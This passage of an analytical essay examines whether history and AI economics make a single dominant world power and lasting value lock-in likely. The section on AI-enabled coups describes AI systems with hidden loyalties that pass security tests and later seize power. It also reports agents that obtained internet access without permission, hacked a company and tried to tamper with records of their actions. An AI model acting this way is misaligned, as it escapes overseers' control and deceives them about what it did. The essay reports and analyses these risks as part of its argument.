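The dates differ by as much as 3,000 years. Another version of Wendt's paper, also titled *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, gives 100 years, and he writes that his argument does not depend on the prediction. Taagepera and Nemčok's figures are also inconsistent. A world state has all the land and all the people, so the curves for area and population should reach it together, but they are 900 years apart in one calculation and 1,300 in the other. Taagepera and Nemčok stress that projections are not predictions, and that the number and size of states have often changed completely within a hundred years.

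The later dates do very little to support the reply to the washing-out objection, because early influence could be lost during the wait. Taagepera and Nemčok's combined estimate is the year 4600. At a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, influence has about an 8% chance of surviving until then, compared with about 82% if a singleton forms in 200 years.

### More states since 1945, and no successful bid for world rule

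The number of states has recently risen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193. Some of the increase comes from older countries that joined late, but most comes from colonies that became independent. At Carneiro's average pace, the number of states would have fallen by about a sixth over the same period. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a study of city and empire sizes since the Bronze Age, treats decolonisation as a complication in a continuing trend towards larger leading powers, from the Dutch to the British to the United States. In *Beyond States and Empires*, Chabal, Feinman and Skalník (2004) conclude that the path to world government that some earlier scholars expected now appears to have been "a flight of fancy".

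Empires have grown in surges. *Upward Sweeps of Empire and City Growth* identifies five major ones, from the Akkadian and Egyptian states to the Mongol conquests and the modern colonial empires. None of these empires came close to ruling the world. The British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land at its peak and lost nearly all of it within a few decades. Jebari and Adler consider it the closest any state has come to global dominance, but it still struggled to impose its will on major powers far from Europe.

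The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that no state can dominate the whole world, because oceans make it too hard to use military power against distant countries. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-endurance drones and cyberweapons have weakened this barrier. They are probably right, but nuclear weapons have created another, since a state that a stronger power could once have overrun may now be able to destroy its attacker's cities.

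Voluntary union has not produced a world state either. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, both grew out of world wars, so another catastrophe might lead to a stronger successor. Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, suggests that states now federate by choice instead of by conquest. This might explain why the wars of the 20th century brought only a modest rise in the average population of nations. He found a strong relationship between voluntary federation and population density (R² = 0.75) in a regression on eleven observations, one per decade. This is weak evidence, because almost any two quantities that rose throughout the century would show a strong relationship. States also give up little of their independence by joining the United Nations, and the five permanent members of its Security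 Council can veto binding action against themselves.

The longer a world state has been possible, the more its absence so far tells us about the future. Forethought argues that a world government has not been technologically feasible for very long, so its absence is weak evidence. Suppose it has been feasible for 150 years, roughly since telegraph cables linked the continents. If the chance of one forming had been 2% a year, the chance of seeing none by now would be 5%, so we have good reason to reject a rate that high. But at 0.5% a year, the chance of seeing none would be 47%, so we can hardly distinguish that rate from zero. Over the next two centuries, 0.5% a year would add up to a 63% chance of a world state. Someone who thinks a world state has been feasible since the first empires, about 5,000 years ago, should put the yearly chance below about 0.06%, if the future resembles the past.

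### How long rulers, governments and doctrines have lasted

Few modern dictatorships have lasted even a few decades. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), Barbara Geddes compared authoritarian governments since the Second World War and found that military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23.

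Scholars disagree about how much rulers' deaths matter. Forethought reports an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began market reforms two years after Mao's death.

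Sandberg and Caplan could both be right. If most dictators lose power to rivals before old age, ending ageing would add little to the average length of their rule. But Stalin and Mao had crushed their rivals, so little except death could remove them. A singleton would be more like their regimes than like the average dictatorship.

The four-year figure is also a poor guide to what would happen if several dangers disappeared at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the average dictator lasts 10 years and faces the same total risk of losing power every year. If ending ageing adds four years, then ageing makes up two-sevenths of that risk. If only ageing remained, the average would rise to 35 years. If ageing disappeared as well, nothing would limit it. Removing one danger adds less time while the others remain, because a ruler who no longer ages can still fall in a coup.

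Doctrines can outlive the governments that adopt them. After a bloody conquest in about 260 BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka took up Buddhist ethics and issued edicts that restricted the killing of animals. His empire collapsed within about fifty years of his death, but Buddhism is still one of the world's largest religions.

The effects of suppression can also outlast the regime that carried it out. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. His forces killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. It has not recovered, although no pope has had Innocent's political power for centuries. Imposing a doctrine is often harder. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later her successor,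 Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. A short-lived regime could therefore permanently destroy a movement against suffering, even if it could not make its own ideas last.

Some of the best quantitative evidence of persistence concerns ordinary laws. *Persistence in Policy*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, covers more than 800 state policies on which American voters had held close referendums since 1900. A proposal that passes with 50.5% of the vote differs from one that fails with 49.5% mostly by luck, so any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the vote itself. Narrow passage made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention after the referendum. These policies lasted far longer than most dictatorships, but the country's constitution stayed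 in place throughout.

Claims about persistence over many centuries often rest on weaker statistics. Economists have linked differences in income or trust between places today to events such as the slave trade. The economist Morgan Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), re-examined 27 such studies. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a hundred adjacent districts provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones, and ordinary significance tests overstate the evidence. When Kelly replaced the historical variable with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map, they often fitted the modern data better than the real variable had. The past may still have lasting effects, but altruists can't safely cite the older studies as proof that early influence lasts for centuries. Freitas-Groff's comparison largely avoids this problem, because which side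 of a close vote a policy falls on is a matter of luck.

### Whether a world power with advanced AI would escape the old dangers

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a world power with AGI might avoid the four dangers that have brought down past states: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion.

A unified world would have no foreign powers to invade it and no richer neighbours. Caplan argues that seeing richer and happier societies abroad made Soviet party members lose faith in their own system. This reasoning is sound, but it nearly follows from the definition of a singleton, and it leaves open whether the members of a union would stay in it.

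Carneiro describes how the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now the US state of Georgia, ran into this problem. Its rulers had left conquered chiefs in office, and when a Spanish expedition arrived in 1560, one subject chiefdom had stopped paying tribute. The chief of Coosa asked the Spaniards to help him regain control of it. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, replaced local chiefs with his own relatives, whom he could trust more. A world state that kept national governments and armies, as Wendt's might, would share Coosa's weakness. Abolishing them would make the world state safer, but countries would be much less likely to join it by choice.

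Future rulers might not age, because medicine could end ageing in humans or because the rulers could be AI systems. An institution could also store copies of an AI system in many places, so that no accident or assassin could destroy them all. Succession would then no longer cause change, but rulers who never die could still change their minds. Ashoka's conversion came about eight years into his reign, and a ruler who lived for thousands of years would have far more time to change in this way. How much the end of ageing would stabilise values therefore depends on whether engineers can build AI systems whose goals stay fixed.

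New technology would stop upsetting societies at what Bostrom calls technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. Forethought argues that a dominant power could be safe well before then, because if it already had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, it is implausible that an invention would help a powerless faction enough to overpower it.

This argument works well for conquest but is less convincing for persuasion. The printing press helped Protestantism by changing people's beliefs, including those of princes the Catholic Church had relied on. New ideas could similarly affect a singleton's officials or AI systems, and military superiority would not protect against them. Some inventions might also weaken central control. Bostrom mentions cryptography, which could make it harder for a singleton that depends on such control to form.

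Forethought distinguishes between revolts that succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and revolts that succeed even though the security forces stay loyal. If AI systems with the ruler's goals did the work of soldiers and police, nobody in the security forces would be left to defect. A ruler with enough of these systems could also defeat any popular uprising. Every past ruler has needed human supporters, so the record of coups is poor evidence about a ruler who needs none.

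However, the people who train or instruct the AI systems could then threaten the ruler as generals can now, and the systems might turn on the ruler if their designers had failed to give them the intended goals. Forethought concedes that nobody yet knows how to give AI systems the intended goals reliably, and thinks that a failure could leave systems with unintended goals in charge of the world. Values could still be locked in, but the people who had tried to shape them would have lost their influence.

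Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their list of four dangers may be incomplete. History can show what happens when one of the four is weak. The Ming dynasty, for example, governed a China much larger than any of its neighbours for 276 years, until a rebel army took Beijing in 1644, after famine and war with the Manchus had weakened the state. But no past government has been free of all four dangers at once. If a fifth danger usually took several thousand years to bring down a government, the historical record would contain almost no trace of it, because the other four have ended nearly every government much sooner.

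## Economic and strategic models of how AI could produce one dominant power

Most projections from history put a world state centuries or millennia away. If they are right, early influence would probably fade before one forms, so the reply to the washing-out objection needs a faster way for a singleton to form. People who think AI could speed this up describe three routes. One company or country could gain a lead that its rivals never close. A small group could take over a leading state with AI systems that obey only that group. Or rival powers could pool some of their power by treaty, perhaps with AI systems that carry out the agreement.

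### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to let one actor dominate the world. In his earlier note on singletons, he explains that such a lead might last because its holder could use superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the fields that matter most for its own security.

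A country might gain this advantage by war, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether economic growth alone could be enough. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this if AI systems and robots did all the work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, and so on, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly, as the essay acknowledges. It illustrates the possibility with this equation:

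Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k is a constant that all countries share. The equation makes a country's growth rate proportional to its output. Suppose that k is 0.001 and that two countries, which neither trade nor copy each other's inventions, start with outputs of 60 and 40. The larger then grows by 6% a year at first and the smaller by 4%.

| Years | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
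|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

The larger country's economy has grown about 200-fold by the time its share reaches 99%. If the two had started at 51% and 49%, the larger would still reach 99%, but it would take about three years longer and require about 2,400-fold growth. With room for only 200-fold growth, the larger country would reach about 90%, and the smaller could then catch up. The value of a small lead therefore depends on how much growth physical limits allow.

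Real countries do trade, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone gained AGI at once, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Since eight times 25% is more than 100%, the comparison only works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

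Leaving the world economy would be expensive, because no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, can only be produced by a long chain of firms in many countries. But if a sudden break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could use the threat of leaving to obtain a trade deal that let it pull ahead. If its economy doubled every year, the loss from leaving would soon be small compared with its output.

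Members of a winning bloc might fear being outgrown in turn. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

Even a country with 90% of world output could lose its lead once its growth reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Settling space could prevent this. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed 90% of the solar system's energy while it was ahead would still have 90% after its rivals had matched its technology. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, because other countries would anticipate the attempt.

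A single company would find all this harder. Forethought considers a company that gains a monopoly on the best AI. Before another company catches up, it must build up more physical capital than the rest of the world owns, about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would need about nine months. But Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, so the company would need almost nine years. According to a later note to the essay, faster doubling is more plausible if a burst of progress in AI software comes first.

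### AI systems that speed up AI research

Such a burst might also create the initial lead. Many researchers expect AI systems to take over AI research and build better AI systems, which would then do the research even faster. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data, and the main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which take factories many months to produce in quantity. In the chip production loop, robots build more factories, which takes years.

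Davidson and his co-authors put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% when chip production is added, leaving aside regulation and conflict. Acceleration from software alone could be the most sudden and would concentrate power the most, in the hands of whoever owned the best chips and algorithms, probably in the United States. If acceleration depends on better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the gains. If it depends on new factories, China's industrial base would matter a great deal. High odds that AI progress will accelerate by some route are therefore weaker evidence for a singleton than they seem, because much of that probability comes from cases where several countries hold something the others need.

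Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the software loop could overcome the tendency of new discoveries to get harder. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model of innovation to show how:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research effort. β measures how quickly discoveries get harder, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If AI does all the research, and better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, then E grows in proportion to A. Software quality then grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

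Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates the paper uses, found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues average these values and calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. This assumes that r stays the same and nothing else slows progress. In two of the three areas, the 90% credible interval for r includes values below 1.

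The same figures imply that an explosion would widen a lead in software quality even if the lead in time stayed the same. Suppose a rival follows the leader along this path four months behind. At today's pace, the leader's software is about 1.9 times as good as the rival's, by the model's measure. After the year and a half, it is about 23 times as good. Unless the leader can slow the rival down, it has about four months to turn this temporary advantage into a lasting one. If progress reaches its limits before the leader does so, the gap closes.

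The advantage would include far more research labor. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's current stock of chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. Leading AI companies now employ thousands.

Two newer models are more cautious. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that in the standard model, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli's alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work each chip can do. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total research output. By Tadepalli's formula, even with unlimited computing power, AI that can do half of all research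 tasks raises output at most about sixfold, and AI that can do 90% of them at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

Capability and efficiency each have a measure like r, which must be above 1 for an explosion to occur. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, so better data could change the 49% substantially. That figure is close to the 50% from Davidson and colleagues, but the two are not independent, since both are extrapolated from past efficiency gains with similar formulas. Tadepalli's model also leaves out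 shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way yet, though the effect has recently been growing.

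Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. These are the company's own figures, and the paper's co-authors include Anthropic and OpenAI staff. The figures measure how much of the work AI does, which could rise sharply even if research as a whole sped up only slightly. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

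According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid improvement in AI is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement. Extra chips and staff could produce rapid growth without such a loop, and delays in the feedback could hide one that was already self-sustaining.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this would require growth so fast, for so long, that only very strong evidence could justify expecting it. Ideas also get harder to find. Economists estimate that sustaining the growth in the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. A process with many steps can go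 no faster than its slowest step, and transistors cannot shrink forever. Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only roughly linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess.

The estimates of r partly answer the point about ideas, because they already allow for discoveries getting harder. But they come from years in which computing power also grew very fast, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the estimates of r higher than they would be with a fixed stock of chips.

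Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Researchers test new ideas by running experiments, and nobody knows whether those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible. Some researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, but these may not show what works at the largest scale. Training a leading model can take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model faster. The supply of text from the internet is also growing too slowly to support even the present pace beyond 2028. In maths and coding, AI systems can learn from their own attempts, but in biology they may depend on slower real-world experiments.

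Even the optimists' figures support Thorstad's point about performance. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could multiply the effective computing power available for AI about ten trillion times before reaching physical limits, and that this would produce roughly four jumps in ability, each the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Four such jumps beyond human level might still give whoever made them first a decisive strategic advantage, at least until a rival made them too. A singleton needs only a lead that is large enough and lasts long enough to act on, so one could still form even if Thorstad is right about runaway intelligence. His arguments do make it more likely that rivals would have time to respond.

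### Copying and sabotage

Rivals could respond by copying the leader, which is usually much easier than inventing something new. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. In AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. According to Forethought, even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph of its performance, made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to its AI, others can also train their own systems on its output.

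The leading country's own firms would spread its technology. An American company with superintelligent AI would still need factories, raw materials and workers, and most of these are in other countries. It might instruct workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The American government could ban such deals, but that would make the United States poorer in the short run and give Chinese AI companies the business.

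Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only with a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc outgrowing authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues, however, that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human would know anything worth stealing and no human spy could join the team. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

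AI companies' leads over one another are currently short. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, published on 7 September 2026, ranked one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI joint first, with 53 points on the firm's combined index. By 29 September, a newer Anthropic model led with 58. Such quick changes make it unlikely that any one company will gain a decisive advantage at today's pace. They don't show that a country's lead is equally fragile, since both companies are American.

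Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, according to work by Edwards and Emberson that Chan and colleagues cite. At today's pace of progress, that lead is far too small for world domination. It could be enough during a software explosion like the one in Chan and colleagues' calculation, but only if the followers failed to catch up or the leader acted within those months. The real gap may also be larger than a comparison of published models shows, because companies use their best systems internally first. A leader could also widen the gap by no longer selling access.

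Rivals who could not copy the leader might attack it. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use an explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that others might act first to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Any state that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing its data centres, and knowing this would deter every major power from trying.

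This threat is a serious obstacle to a slow, public bid for dominance, especially one that needs enormous new data centres. It works less well against a software explosion, which could take place inside existing buildings. Chan and colleagues note that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders seeing it. Rivals would have to decide whether to risk war on incomplete information, perhaps within a few months. Secrecy might make an attack more likely, since a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst. If sabotage worked, it would keep the world multipolar, and early influence would remain exposed to the competition that the reply was meant to avoid.

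### Seizing control of a leading state

A government that had to satisfy voters, companies and allies might never make the effort that Forethought thinks necessary, but a small group that controlled the government might. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how AI could let such a group take power, even in an established democracy.

Rulers and people plotting to seize power have always needed human supporters, who could refuse to help. The report describes three ways AI could remove that protection.

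- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person alone, even when an order is illegal.
- **Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI company could build systems that secretly serve that person. Military robots might pass every security test, go into service with the army, and later carry out a coup. If such systems helped to design their successors, they could pass the hidden loyalty on.
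- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. They could use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computer networks until they were strong enough to take over.

These could work together. A company executive with exclusive access might persuade a president to automate the army with systems secretly loyal to the executive. A coup would give the group only one country, but the group would find it easier than an elected government would to overcome the rest of the world. AI systems running the economy on its behalf could block any sale that might help a foreign rival, however profitable. A coup could therefore give a country the coordination it would otherwise lack in trying to outgrow the rest of the world.

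The main practical difficulty for plotters is getting AI systems to obey them. In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents set up a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. Plotters would need far more reliable systems, since one disobedient system could expose them. But the systems would not need to be perfect, because people who fear losing power may accept the risk.

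Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against such misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, wider sharing of the strongest systems, and government purchases from several independent suppliers. These measures would help most against plotters in a single company. A head of government who controlled the auditors would be much harder to stop.

If a group planned a coup, decades of altruists' work to make voters care about animals or digital minds would matter only if it had influenced the plotters or had led to laws or company rules that prevented the coup. People who carry out coups are also unlikely to have typical morals.

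### Merging power by treaty

The other routes leave losers who have strong reason to resist. Rival powers could avoid a dangerous contest by agreeing in advance to share control. Bostrom mentions that a singleton everyone had agreed to beforehand could also divide the gains more fairly, whereas a state that won a technological race might keep them for itself.

Countries can break treaties, but MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that AI could make some treaties permanently binding. Two countries would agree on terms, and each would build its military and police AI systems to comply with them. Each would also inspect the other's systems to check that they did. Once these systems controlled all the important weapons, neither government could break the agreement, because its own forces would not help it do so. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race and avoid the risk of war.

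The inspection is the part most likely to fail. Each side would have to understand the other's neural networks well enough to predict what they would do in situations that had never arisen. Researchers cannot do this yet, although MacAskill thinks future advances could make it possible in principle. Each side would also need to know that the other had no secret army of different systems. Chan and colleagues cite *Verification for International AI Governance* and similar reports on how states could check agreements on AI development, but that is easier than checking an army's loyalty.

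A treaty would not always create a singleton. Two powers that agreed only to stay out of each other's territory would remain separate. But if they gave a jointly built system the final say over weapons, taxes and territory, and the strength to stop either side from leaving, that system would be a single top-level agency in Bostrom's sense. States have never given up so much by agreement, and a cautious government has more reason to refuse a treaty that nobody can leave than one it could leave.

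A treaty to share power probably has the best chance while several powers are close to each other and none can be sure of winning the race. A country that expects to win gains little by sharing power, and one that has already lost has nothing to offer in return. Current leads of a few months meet these conditions, but an intelligence explosion could quickly change that.

Governments took some small steps in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents and a series of talks (Axios 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'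 AI development*). The channel might prevent a mistaken attack, and habits of auditing might one day help with inspections. But neither step transfers any power, and the accord is only between one government and its own country's companies. The steps are evidence that the two governments worry about the technology, but hardly any evidence that they would merge control over it.

The treaty route usually produces a written text, which altruists outside the negotiations can try to influence. A clause against cruelty to digital minds, for example, could last as long as the treaty. But a concern that neither side raises could be left out for just as long.

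### A balance of power that never changes

A singleton may never form if deterrence works and no treaty goes far enough to create one. Early influence could still last through a multipolar lock-in, in which each power's share of the world stays fixed because attacking takes far more resources than defending (defence-dominance).

Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill's argument depends on defence still being easier than attack at technological maturity, when no later weapon could upset the balance. He thinks this is most plausible in space, where an attacker would have to cross the enormous distance between stars to reach a defender with a whole star's energy. If star systems are that easy to hold, whoever settles a star first can keep it for as long as they like.

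The first division of the stars would then strongly affect who owned them in the long run, though later trades and gifts could change the shares. Under a rule of finders keepers, the powers that were strongest when settlement began would own almost everything from then on, and if a world body auctioned the stars, the richest would. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

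Each power would still need a way to keep its values from changing. MacAskill thinks a country could use AI systems to enforce its founding rules at home without ruling anyone else. A power that did this and also kept its stars could preserve the values of its early citizens, even if its neighbours held quite different ones.

This kind of influence is narrower than influence over a singleton. Suppose ten powers each hold a tenth of the settled stars, and altruists win over one of them. They then affect a tenth of the stars for as long as the balance holds. A one in ten chance of winning over a singleton would have the same expected reach but would usually achieve nothing, so winning over one power among ten is safer. But strong defences would protect cruel powers as well as kind ones, so the kind power could do little about a cruel neighbour except offer trade or argue.

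Competition on the way to such a balance could also undo the influence before it became secure. If the stars go to whoever arrives first, the powers have to race, and Hanson's model suggests that races reward colonists who spend nothing on other goals. Concern for suffering would have the best chance if the powers agreed how to divide the stars before the first craft left, or if the race were short enough that a slightly slower power still got a large share. The race might be that short if craft flew directly to distant stars.

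## Engineering arguments that a dominant power could hold its values fixed

A power that has beaten or merged with its rivals still has to keep its own values from changing. Past rulers tried to do this with constitutions, priests and secret police, but their successors changed things anyway. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, mostly on engineering grounds, that advanced AI would supply the means those rulers lacked.

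### What the authors claim, and how sure they are

Forethought's claims all assume AGI. An institution could then store a detailed set of values far into the future without losing any of it. With enough investment, it could also staff itself with AI systems that competently pursue those values until something external stops them or the values require them to stop. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

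These are claims about feasibility, not likelihood. The authors allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change. They also think someone could reasonably expect extinction, evolution towards whatever reproduces best, or moral reflection that leads everyone to the same goal. But they consider it unlikely that the future will stay unpredictable for ever.

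They call an institution stable if an observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours would expect it to last. They estimate at least a 20% chance that a society that stays stable for a trillion years is possible, which is higher than the chance that anyone will build one.

| Part of the argument | How sure the authors are |
|---|---|
| Storing values without loss | Solid |
| Surviving disasters and rebellion, once dominant | Solid, apart from alien civilisations |
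| Building AI systems with the intended goals, and keeping those goals from drifting | Somewhat less certain, though they know of no credible objection to total stability |
| Stability for millions of years on Earth | Especially confident |
| Stability for a trillion years, leaving aliens aside | More likely than not possible, and at least 20% on a cautious reading |

Few people have worked on the argument. It grew out of *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021), an unfinished report that Riedel, a physicist, wrote while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report argued that if AGI with stable goals exists, it could feasibly fix its goals permanently. This assumes much of what a founder would need. The later paper assumes less, because it lets individual AI systems change their goals now and then and examines whether the institution around them could correct for it.

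In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the two weakest points in his case that this may be the most important century in history. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and relies on Riedel's informal notes for the technical part. Karnofsky thinks most of his case survives without lock-in. Without it, the reply to the washing-out objection could rely only on a balance of power that never changes.

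### Storing values as minds

Constitutions and scriptures preserve words, but later readers have to guess how the writers would have applied them to new situations. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, did not record enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas created by modern technology. Forethought suggests that a future institution could preserve its founders' minds instead of relying on texts. It might use whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. If emulation comes too late, the founders could train an AI system by discussing many borderline cases with it, and leave it a large store of data about themselves.

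MacAskill describes the same idea in his Forethought essay. It would be as if Americans could settle constitutional questions by asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of relying on the Supreme Court's interpretation.

A stored mind could help preserve values that are hard to write down. A founder who cared about cruelty would not have to define it for every kind of insect, robot or simulated creature that might exist, because the stored mind could judge each case as it came up. This would not work for some values, since a founder may object to locking anything in, or may want decisions made by a procedure that cannot stay stable for long.

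### Error correction and distant copies

A stored mind is a very long string of ones and zeros, and memory chips occasionally flip one. The simplest protection is to store each bit several times and regularly reset every copy to whatever most copies hold. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with less extra storage. Repetition also protects calculations, if separate machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. For a calculation with *w* steps, the hardware needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows only in proportion to log(*w*), so very long calculations remain practical.

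In a 2022 discussion of Forethought's paper, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (8 million billion bits) intact for a billion years. Finnveden calculated the answer from a published memory-chip failure rate of about 1.5 bit flips per 100 billion bits per day. He assumed that the system resets each group of copies to the majority value once a day.

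| Copies of each bit | State of the petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99% of the bits have flipped at least once |
| 3 | About 2 million errors |
| 5 | No errors at all, with a probability of about 99.99% |

An earthquake or a careless operator could still destroy all five copies in one building. Finnveden therefore proposes five sites with five copies each. He assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of loss on any day and that staff replace a lost site within a day. The chance that all five sites fail on the same day is then about 0.04% over the billion years. Storing the petabyte this way takes 25 petabytes, a trivial expense for a government.

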